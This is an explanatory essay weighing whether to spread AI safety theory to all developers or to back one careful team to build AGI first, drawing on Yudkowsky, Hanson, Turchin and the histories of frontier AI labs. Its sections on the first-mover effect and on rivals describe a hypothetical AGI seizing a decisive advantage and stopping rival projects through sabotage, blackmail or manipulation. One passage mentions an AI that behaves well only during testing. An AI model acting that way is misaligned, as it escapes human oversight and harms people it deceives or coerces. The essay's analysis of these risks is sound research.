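# Spreading AI safety theory widely or backing one team to build safe AGI first

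## The two strategies and where the question comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Many people who study AGI fear that it could act against its makers' intentions, with catastrophic results, and they disagree about what to do. One strategy is to concentrate money, talent and political support in a single safety-focused developer so that it reaches AGI first. The other is to spread knowledge of how to build AGI safely among all developers, because its supporters believe nobody can choose which developer will finish first.

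Anyone who can contribute money or skill faces this choice. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Money on that scale could pay for researchers and computing power at one company, but in two recent cases funders supported other work. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a safety research group that had started in 2023 with $143,000. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to help American, British and European agencies learn to test every leading company's models.

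A researcher faces the same choice when offered a job at a frontier AI company. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls such a job an important option for someone who wants to reduce catastrophic risk, but says its impact is hard to assess. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one reason for this difficulty, which is that a company may contractually forbid staff to share safety discoveries outside the company. An engineer who joins the careful company may then strengthen it with a finding that no other company can use.

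### The terms

Safety theory is knowledge of why advanced AI systems may act against their makers' intentions and how to build them so that they do not. One old problem it would address is how a program can keep rewriting its own source code while keeping the same overall goal. In an interview that Karnofsky (2011) wrote up for the charity evaluator GiveWell, staff of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this as a main problem. A developer with a solution could let its system improve itself and know what the improved version would be trying to do.

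Best practices are the procedures that put safety theory to use, such as evaluations, risk thresholds, security rules and incident reporting. For example, a company might decide before training a model not to release it if tests show that it can help an amateur make a pathogen. Dissemination means giving theory and practices to all or most developers, through publication, training, direct exchange or sale. A laboratory does this when it posts its method for detecting when a model is lying online for anyone to download free.

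The other terms describe competition between developers. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next one, in time or capability. The safety cost, which many writers call the alignment tax, is the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make its system safe. Suppose that proper safety checks take five months. A company with a twelve-month lead can run them and still finish first, but a company with a two-month lead cannot. A race is competition in which each developer gains by being first and so has a motive to cut safety. If the company with the two-month lead shortens its tests because it suspects its rival of doing the same, the two are in a race, even if both would rather test properly.

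### Warnings, methods and practices

People who talk of "spreading AI safety" can mean at least three different things, and each affects developers in its own way.

A warning that AGI may be dangerous can reach ministers and investors who will never read a technical paper. They also learn from it that AGI may be possible and very powerful, which some will take as a reason to pursue it. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, blamed MIRI's early plan to build a safe AGI itself for drawing DeepMind and OpenAI into the race. A commenter replied that Dai had conflated the decision to build AGI with the decision to warn loudly about it, and that MIRI could have made either without the other. The commenter doubted that the plan to build had sped anyone up and thought the case against the warnings was stronger, though the warnings had also helped create the field of safety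 research. This seems right, if incomplete, because DeepMind took a very different technical direction from MIRI's.

Technical methods are different because a developer can apply one without sharing the worry behind it. But a method may help people build AGI as well as make it safe. The Singularity Institute's staff told Karnofsky they were holding back because publishing knowledge of general use for building AGI could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky thought they were too cautious and suggested that they prove their skill by publishing in benign areas, such as speech recognition and language translation. Translation was an unlucky example, because research on machine translation led in 2017 to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

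Organisational practices carry less of that danger. A rival learns almost nothing about how to train a better model from a rule about who may copy a model's files. But a company can adopt such practices on paper and then consider the matter closed. This concern came up early. *AI Risk and Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) listed raising awareness and forming a team to build safe AI as options that people worried about AI might invest in. In the discussion below the post, one participant said that getting AGI researchers to admit there might be safety issues was over 90% of the battle. Another answered that such an admission could be worse than none if the researchers came to believe that following a set of guidelines dealt with the issues. Both were guessing, because no one could yet observe such guidelines in use.

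### Local and global solutions

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) offers the classification that best fits this choice. A local solution makes one AI system safe, for example by giving it good goals or confining it. A global solution ensures that no AI system anywhere on Earth is dangerous. The paper notes that most proposals in the literature are local, and that a local solution cannot by itself determine what happens to the world, because someone else may build a system without it. A local solution becomes global in one of two ways. Either an outside mechanism, such as an international agreement, brings it to every developer, or the first AI built on it becomes the only power in the world.

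(Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had sorted strategies in 2008 by how many people must cooperate for them to work, which is a related division.)

Turchin and colleagues divide global solutions into four groups by the number and kind of AI systems that would exist: no AI; one AI, which prevents the creation of dangerous others; many AIs that police one another; and humans who merge with AI or form part of it. Both strategies are in the "one AI" group, with backing one team under the heading "Concentrate the Best AI Researchers to Create a Powerful and Safe AI First" and spreading safety theory under "Help Others to Create Safe AI".

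The model for concentration is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. The best minds would gather in one place and work out how to build AI and how to make it safe together. If they were years ahead of everyone else, they would have extra time to think about safety before anyone could overtake them, which the paper calls a safety time gap. Concentration would also avoid a situation where one organisation understands safety and another builds the AI. The paper cites the Manhattan scientists' study of whether a bomb could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and contrasts it with the Soviet Union later exploding a bomb over its own troops. A couple of examples from one technology are weak evidence that first efforts are more careful than later ones.

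The argument for helping others is that the team that works out the best safety theory is unlikely to also finish AGI first, unless it belongs to an international collaboration. Safety researchers should therefore try to persuade the other teams to adopt the best theory available. The authors suggest training AI researchers, making public recommendations and even selling safety as a service, but they consider this a global solution only if there are ways to reach all significant AI players. How hard that is depends on who counts as significant. In 2019 the authors estimated that there were very roughly a hundred AI teams, but most of the research came from about ten large companies, few enough to approach individually.

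This scheme classes dissemination as an indirect measure that raises the chance that the first AI will be safe. In a "one AI" world, the theory only has to reach whoever turns out to be first. If no AI dominates, it would have to reach every developer, and each of them would have to keep using it. Backing one team would work less well in that case, since it would be only a local solution that produces one safe system among many others.

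### How MIRI changed its aim

MIRI has been on both sides of the question. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality (MIRI, 2024). In an early text reproduced in the forum post *Is rushing Friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, the institute expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had decided that the assumption about morality was wrong. The institute turned to what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI with goals that are good for people.

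According to Turchin and colleagues, MIRI planned in the 2000s to create the first Friendly AI itself, but by 2019 its goal was to facilitate research on safety solutions for others to implement. Documents from the time confirm the direction of the change but show that it happened later and less neatly than this account suggests. In 2011, MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build Friendly AI, which might cost several million dollars a year once the right team existed. At the time, the whole institute spent about $500,000 a year.

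In early 2013 MIRI rewrote its mission statement, and the wording was a compromise between Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) gives the text. MIRI would first do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary, and he noted that few people gave a non-profit much chance of being first. Yudkowsky had more confidence in the idea of MIRI building it, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) he still summed up the mission as "just go do it". A later mission statement, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gives the aim as developing "formal tools" for the design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems, which means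 supplying tools to those who build them.

People who knew the institute disagree about how far it ever planned to build AGI itself. One commenter on Wei Dai's post, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered the strategy as making technical progress, growing a public field of research, and improving the judgement of the people who will make the big decisions. Others in the thread pointed to writings from 2001 that set out a plan to build AGI. Both accounts can be right, since they describe different years. The first commenter also recalled that MIRI kept its research confidential by default for four or five years, and thought it possible that some of that work aimed at building an aligned system.

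By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders judged that the research push they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 they put policy and public communication ahead of research. These changes don't show that dissemination is the better strategy. An institute of MIRI's size would have struggled to compete with a large company at building AGI, even with a sound plan. Wei Dai thinks MIRI retreated mainly because of new evidence of how hard the technical problem is. That evidence matters for both strategies, because a safety theory has to be developed before it can be spread.

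### Alternatives, and what the choice turns on

Several positions fall outside these two strategies. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values. Turchin and colleagues considered a worldwide ban unfeasible without a powerful global government to enforce it. A slowdown would be less drastic, but AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* reports the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that it would mostly hold back the careful companies and let the reckless ones build AGI first. Others put their hope in many AIs, whose combined intelligence they expect to exceed that of any rogue system, so that the group could contain it. Advocates of a halt reject the race to build AGI. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone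 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that good intentions make no difference when nobody understands how to control the result.

For people who expect AGI to come anyway and think that a usable safety theory exists or soon will, the choice of strategy depends on four questions. The first is whether one safe AGI would protect everyone. If the first system can stop or contain dangerous ones, it is enough for the team that builds it to be careful, but if it cannot, every later developer needs the theory too. The second is whether a careful team can lead while its safety checks give rivals time to catch up. The third is whether other developers would use a theory that slows them down, even if someone gave it to them. The fourth is whether sharing the theory would speed them up, either by making their systems more capable or by making them feel safe enough to hurry. The answers may favour different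 strategies. Turchin and colleagues argue for helping other teams because they believe both that the first AGI will decide everything and that the careful team will probably not build it, so they want whoever does to have the theory.

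## Whether one safe AGI would protect everyone

Whether a team that builds the first AGI safely also prevents other people's accidents depends on what its AGI can do about later projects. Yudkowsky examined this question in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

### Strategies sorted by who must cooperate

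Yudkowsky sorts strategies against any large risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. For example, a worldwide promise never to build AGI would be unanimous if one secret project could ruin it. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group to cooperate, such as most of a country's legislators. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to finish a particular task.

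Yudkowsky thought strategies that require unanimous cooperation were unworkable, and AI looked like an especially bad case for them. A government that wants to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch for plutonium and isotope centrifuges. But computers were already everywhere in 2008, and he noted that even wristwatches and dishwashers contained the raw materials for AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and other colleagues, also says a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce. Developers now train the most capable models in huge data centres that an inspector could find, so a treaty among the countries that host them is easier to imagine than it was then. But Yudkowsky also expected laptops to become as powerful as earlier supercomputers, and if he is right, such a treaty would get weaker every year.

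Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they usually take decades and a lot of luck. Yudkowsky thought local strategies were more plausible in most cases. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but it is much easier than bringing about global political change.

The kind of strategy that can work for AI depends on what the first AIs are able to do, which people can't choose. The chapter describes four possibilities.

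| What AI turns out to be like | What people have to do |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones | Majoritarian: make most AIs Friendly |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and one Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unFriendly ones | Easy local: build one Friendly AI at some point |
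| The first AI past some threshold can exterminate humanity if it is unFriendly, and can protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly | Difficult local: make the first AI past the threshold Friendly |
| One unFriendly AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly ones do, and no AI can stop researchers from building more | Unanimous: make every AI Friendly, every time |

Spreading safety theory widely makes the most sense if a majority of Friendly AIs can contain the rest. Few researchers want to build something that will kill them, so once anyone knows how to build a Friendly AI, others can copy the method. A legislature could help by requiring developers to publish their safety strategies. Some developers would still build unsafe AIs by mistake, but the Friendly majority could contain those AIs.

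The easy local case needs institutions that can reliably tell a Friendly AI from an unFriendly one and give the Friendly one power they can take back. An AI that behaves well only during testing would defeat this arrangement.

### The first-mover effect

Backing one team suits the difficult local case, in which the outcome for everyone depends mainly on the first system to cross some threshold of capability. Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect and uses humans as his example. Chimpanzees are our very close relatives, but humans developed language and technology slightly earlier and ended up with all the power.

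Yudkowsky gives three ways one AI could get decisively ahead of its rivals. An AI that becomes able to improve itself might reach superintelligence within weeks, before any other project gets to the same point. Or two AIs might be almost level, with one solving protein folding three days before the other and inventing molecular nanotechnology six hours before it. The leader could then use that technology to disable its rival's research. Or the first AI to take over the internet's computers might keep every other AI off them, and then slow rival projects through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or manipulation.

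Bostrom later called the position that all three winners hold a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete domination of the world. The three cases require very different leads. A six-hour lead is enough only if nanotechnology works as well as Yudkowsky supposed and an AI can build it almost at once. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, solved much of the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020, and no nanotechnology followed within days. This is only mild evidence against his scenario, since AlphaFold is a narrow tool that does not make plans.

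Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were most likely, which would be enough to explain why he favoured the difficult local strategy. He also argued that people who were unsure should plan for rapid growth. An AI that stays Friendly through very rapid growth should stay Friendly through slow growth, while a method that relies on slow growth could fail completely if growth is fast. Similarly, cars can cross a bridge designed for trucks, but trucks may be unable to cross one designed for cars. He added that people are likely to prepare for slow growth, rightly or not, because they find it more intuitive and comforting.

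Yudkowsky added that if no sharp jumps occur, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly, and the technical work done for the harder case would still be useful. The switch may be harder than it sounds. By his own account a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so a team that waits to see whether intelligence jumps may have no time left to build a movement. A team that kept its work secret would also have to persuade other developers to trust a theory they had never seen. One commenter on his post *What I Think, If Not Why* compared Friendliness theory to the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which is no use if you keep it secret. The commenter made an exception for someone supremely confident of programming the AI first.

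### Dealing cards until the bad one appears

The unanimous case is hopeless. Yudkowsky compares it to dealing cards from a pack one after another, which will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. With a real pack, the chance that the ace has not appeared after n cards is (52 − n)/52, which is 81% after ten cards and zero after fifty-two. AI projects are more like a pack where the dealer puts each card back and reshuffles before dealing the next, because one project's success does not make the next one any safer.

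Suppose that each of n projects independently causes a catastrophe with probability p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. With ten projects and a 5% risk from each, this is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With fourteen projects it drops below half, and with fifty it is about 8%. Making each project safer helps a lot while there are few of them. If each project's risk is only 1%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90% with ten projects, but only 37% with a hundred. However small p is, this chance approaches zero as n grows, unless something stops further projects.

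Now suppose a funder makes one of the ten projects perfectly safe and the other nine carry on as before. The chance of survival rises only from 60% to 63% (0.95^9).

The result changes if the safe AGI comes first and reduces the danger from the others. If it removes a share b of each later project's risk, the chance of survival is (1 − p(1 − b))^(n − 1). With nine later projects, that chance is 80% if the first AGI removes half of the risk from each, and 96% if it removes nine-tenths. Almost all of the benefit of backing one team therefore comes from its AGI reducing the risk from other projects, rather than from the team avoiding an accident of its own.

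In Yudkowsky's card analogy, the pack also has an ace of hearts, which stands for a Friendly superintelligence. If dealing stops when either of the two aces comes up, disaster is no longer inevitable in the long run. Suppose each new project has probability p of causing a catastrophe and probability q of producing an AGI that ends the danger from all others. A safe AGI that does not interfere with other projects does not count toward q. The chance that things end well is q + (1 − p − q)q + (1 − p − q)²q + …, which equals q/(p + q). If p and q are both 5%, the chance is 50%. If q is 20% and p is 5%, it is 80%.

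All of this assumes that projects fail independently. If every developer copies the same flawed safety method, they succeed or fail together, and ten projects are not much more dangerous than one. A small disaster at one company might also frighten the others into being careful. But later projects may be riskier than early ones, because cheaper computing lets less skilled people try. Yudkowsky jokingly proposed a version of Moore's law in which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

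### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, didn't believe one project could get far enough ahead to stop the others. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias* and later published the exchange as a book.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that good architecture comes from a few deep insights. A small team with the right insights could therefore build an AI with fairly little data. Once the AI understood its own design well enough to write textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before that, it could improve every part of itself and would quickly reach the limits of its hardware. Participants in the debate called this rapid self-improvement "foom".

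Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms. He thought a capable AI would need an enormous amount of detailed knowledge, more than any single project could produce. Firms would trade parts and knowledge, as they do in other industries, so an advance at one would soon help the rest. A project that didn't share would get nothing from the others and fall behind.

Later developments partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that a small group of programmer-teachers, and later a large pool of electronic data, would be enough to educate an AI. Developers needed huge quantities of text from the beginning, and several companies now have models of similar ability, much as Hanson would have expected. But the transformer, a single idea about architecture, changed the whole field. It gave no one a lasting monopoly because its inventors at Google published it.

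The two positions may also describe different periods. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* pointed out that Hanson was discussing the period after people learn to run copies of human minds on computers, when he expected no group to dominate. Yudkowsky was discussing the arrival of superintelligence, and expected either one dominant group or a high risk of total war. Both could be right if a long time separates the two events. Someone who accepts this might favour spreading safety theory widely for now and still worry about a first mover later.

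### Whether self-improvement is abrupt or gradual

People disagree about who would win partly because they disagree about how fast AI capability will grow. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rival. If capability, measured on some scale, doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable at any given moment. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Faster growth turns a modest lead in time into a very large lead in power, provided the rival does not speed up too.

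Yudkowsky's main argument for a sharp jump is an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If k is below one, the reaction dies away. At k = 1.0006, the neutron intensity in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, because about 1,200 generations of neutrons fit into that time and 1.0006 to the power of 1,200 is roughly two. At k = 0.9994, the intensity would have roughly halved in the same time. The physicists had added material steadily, but the pile behaved very differently once k passed one. In Yudkowsky's analogy, k is the average number of further improvements that one self-improvement makes possible.

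The analogy also offers some comfort that Yudkowsky does not draw from it, since a developer approaching the threshold should notice human work yielding more and more. While k is below one, an improvement made by a human researcher leads to 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k), improvements in total. That is two when k is 0.5, ten when k is 0.9 and more than 1,600 when k is 0.9994. But the threshold is harder to predict for AI than it was for Fermi, who had calculated in advance that his pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. AI research doesn't come in uniform layers, and the companies best placed to measure k have commercial reasons to keep the result secret.

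An AI may also be able to improve only part of itself. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* imagined a program that learns to tidy up the loops in its own code, becomes a little faster, and then has nothing left to tidy. The commenter expected machines to take over more and more of the work of improving machines, with people gradually dropping out. Another replied that a program clever enough to learn one such trick would go on to learn others, each a bit faster than the last, but admitted that the later ones might be harder to find and worth less. Yudkowsky later made this the central issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he called it returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself.

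By 2025 people could examine real systems. According to *Fortune* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that existing AI tools were a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though they did not update their own code without human help. Altman was promoting his own industry, and he gave no measurement. The article also covers the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jeff Clune and a team from the Japanese company Sakana AI had published a few weeks earlier. The researchers tested a coding agent on programming tasks, had it study its performance logs, and let it rewrite its code to do better. After many rounds its score on one well-known benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. However, the agent rewrote only the tools and instructions around a language model, not the model itself. This is close to the program that tidies its own loops, although the gain was much larger than that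 commenter's account suggested.

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* takes it as established that leading models can write and refine their own software, and asks whether the process can ever become self-sustaining. In the most recent answer, from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues describe feedback loops in AI development that are not yet self-sustaining.

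So far, the evidence favours gradual improvement. This weakens the case for a first mover whose power appears overnight, but it cannot rule out a later jump, because AI could still be below a threshold, as Fermi's pile was before its chain reaction became self-sustaining. A first-mover effect also may not need an overnight jump. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) found some of Yudkowsky's claims about speed implausible, but noted that his argument needs only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. That seems right only if the leader can keep its methods to itself for those two years.

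### What a winner would have to do about rivals

A team with a powerful, safe AGI would still have to use it to stop others from building dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's examples of how to do this include sabotage and blackmail. He also left room for "some other creative solution", which could be gentler. The AGI might find flaws in other developers' systems before they cause harm, or make the world's computer networks and laboratories much harder to attack. But the chapter is pessimistic about defence in general. People made guns centuries before bulletproof vests, used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and still have no shield that can stop a nuclear explosion. If destructive AI has the same advantage over defences, defending against later projects will be harder than preventing them.

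Stopping rivals from building AGI risks war. Hanson told Yudkowsky that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky thought this unfair. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than adopt its programmers' values, and he imagined it setting up better rules for the world and then fading into the background. Hanson has the stronger point, because a rival government will act on what it believes about the AI. It can't inspect the AI's goals and has little reason to trust its builders' description of them. Turchin and colleagues also object that a system meant to stop rivals could provoke a war before it has stopped anyone.

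The first AGI would be harder to protect if it gained power slowly. Hanson observed that if a foom took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. One commenter replied that a project can keep a secret for two years, and others gave Apple's products and Google's source code as examples. Commercial secrets are a weak comparison, since nobody responds to an unreleased product with military force. A sceptic asked what the project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the team changed the AI's goals. Another commenter thought the AI might be safe in the open if it were also the best search engine available, because people seldom destroy something they find useful. That would protect the AI, but it would not stop anyone from building another.

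Asya Bergal, a researcher who has worked on AI risk, describes an even harder scenario for the winner, in which many people become able to build unsafe AGI soon after someone builds the first safe one. This could happen if the methods are widely known and computing is cheap. The n in the formula would then be much larger than ten. With a thousand builders, each posing a risk of only one in a thousand, the world survives with a probability of about 37%. Disabling a few rival laboratories would do little good. The winner would have to watch or control computing everywhere, or give the world defences strong enough to survive repeated accidents.

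Most people who want to back a careful team would not want it to do such things. They might prefer an AGI that obeys the law, limits its own power and leaves other companies alone. Yudkowsky argues that AIs that deliberately stay below a fixed level of ability make no difference to the outcome if they cannot defeat the unlimited ones or prevent people from building them. The same is true of an AGI that could stop its rivals but whose owners will not let it. Its team could still share its safety theory with the other developers. The protection would then come from dissemination, and the team's lead would have made the research possible.

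## Whether a safety-focused team can stay ahead and stay careful

Even if the first safe AGI could protect everyone, backing one team would help only if four more things were true:

1. Supporters can recognise a careful team in advance.
2. Their support can put that team ahead.
3. The team will spend its lead on safety.
4. The team will stay careful under pressure.

Staying ahead and staying careful conflict, because the time a team spends on safety work shortens its lead, and it feels the most pressure to cut that work short when its rivals are close.

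Some supporters make a more modest claim. In 2022 Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that it would help if the leading company were more careful than the one behind it. He gave a hypothetical choice between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook reaching it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever safety measures researchers had worked out by then, even if they took time and money, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander admitted that a thirty-year gap might be different, since safety research could improve enough in that time to convince even sceptics. His argument therefore works best when the careless company is close behind.

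### The best case for a careful leader

Supporters of an AI company can check its founders' records. Shane Legg wrote his PhD thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has said that when superintelligence is near, it may be best to stop improving the systems and study them in minute detail with help from the world's best mathematicians. A funder could reasonably expect these two to take safety more seriously than most people building AI.

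A new company can also overtake the established ones. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who has long funded work on AI risk, led its first investment round. Three years later Anthropic had the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles by combining scores from more than 50 tests. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first model to beat OpenAI's GPT-4.

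At least one company has given up a lead for the sake of safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic had kept its promise to be careful, but the public race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when, by its own account, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

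Anthropic also argued in *Core Views* that good safety research needs access to the strongest models. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods work only on them. An AI that checks another's work, for example, must be good enough to find the mistakes. Alexander noted that the big companies gave their safety teams good funding and access to the latest models, and he feared that the safety movement would lose both if it turned against the companies.

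Outsiders depend on that access less than they once did. Some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone can download and study these open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models. Researchers can do a lot of safety work on models that far behind. But a researcher who wants to test a frontier model before its release, or to see how a change in training affects it, still needs the company's permission.

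### What the Manhattan Project shows

Turchin and colleagues expect a first project to be more careful than later ones. Their main evidence is that the Manhattan Project scientists studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, and Hans Bethe's calculations soon persuaded most of his colleagues that it would not happen. By contrast, the paper describes how Indian scientists dropped explosives meant for their country's first bomb while assembling it, though the explosives did not go off.

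The details are less flattering to the Americans. LA-602, the report on atmospheric ignition that Turchin and colleagues cite, dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, and still recommends further work. Los Alamos also had assembly accidents. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, two physicists there, died in 1945 and 1946 after separate slips of the hand with the same plutonium core.

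The Manhattan Project is an even weaker precedent for a leader that slows down. It began because scientists feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left on moral grounds. Almost everyone else carried on at full speed. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, so the Americans had a lead of about four years, though they could not have known this then.

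### Four companies founded over safety

Alexander observed that safety advocates had started the best AI companies out of concern for safety. He speculated that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could double-check everything at leisure instead of racing. This one-team strategy may have been realistic in 2010, because few people were trying to build AGI then. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind later sought more independence but didn't get it, and in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group.

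OpenAI began partly because its founders did not trust Google with AGI. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Alexander thought its creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, and he couldn't fully work out the founders' reasoning. The email suggests the founders expected a race in any case and did not want Google to win it.

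The founders soon distrusted one another as well. In September 2017 two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI would let him become a dictator himself.

Open Philanthropy also backed OpenAI that year, recommending a grant of $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and had interviewed the Singularity Institute in 2011, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from this partnership, which would give it some influence over how OpenAI approached safety.

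The board had less power than it appeared to have. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, four directors removed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors then left the board. In July 2023 OpenAI had also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, and the original non-profit owns about a quarter of it.

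Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more concerned with safety. According to Alexander, most of the $580 million it raised in 2022 came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed them. He added that well-informed people already disagreed about whether Anthropic had become the kind of company it was founded to guard against. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

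Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, without short-term commercial pressure. It would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without selling anything. Gross left for Meta a few months later. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release some systems along the way after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to prepare for it.

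DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each became a leading competitor, while Safe Superintelligence has so far competed mostly for money and staff. Their effect on the speed of the race is less clear. Someone would probably have built large language models from Google's transformer even without OpenAI. But Google rushed out its own chatbot in response to ChatGPT, and might otherwise have waited longer to release its models. Anthropic probably changed the pace less than OpenAI did, because two strong companies were already competing when it arrived.

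For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 and asked what mistakes their community had made. One of the most common answers was that it had supported the leading AGI companies, which led to a race. There was no consensus, and another common answer was that campaigning for a pause had been unhelpful. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI.

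This history makes it hard to believe that outsiders can reliably pick a careful team. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and eventually left. Sutskever was its chief scientist for most of its existence, voted to remove its chief executive, and then signed a letter asking for him back. A donor who reads the company's published plans and talks to its leaders a few times a year knows far less than either of them did.

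Donors' money also matters less than it used to. In 2017, $30 million could buy a seat on OpenAI's board. Two years later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Coefficient Giving expects to spend about a third as much on AI safety in 2026 as Safe Superintelligence raised before it had a product. Talented staff and political support may still make a difference, but a funder who wants to decide which company leads is probably too late.

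### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 held the top place on Epoch's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top place, half of them for about seven weeks or less. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes of lead, but Epoch counts models, so some of these changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place on 12 September 2024, and o1 replaced it on 17 December and stayed first until late March, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Globaia, which draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023. A company's lead therefore usually lasts a few months.

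The margins are also thin. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a gap far too small to show which was ahead. Epoch counts any increase over the top score as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

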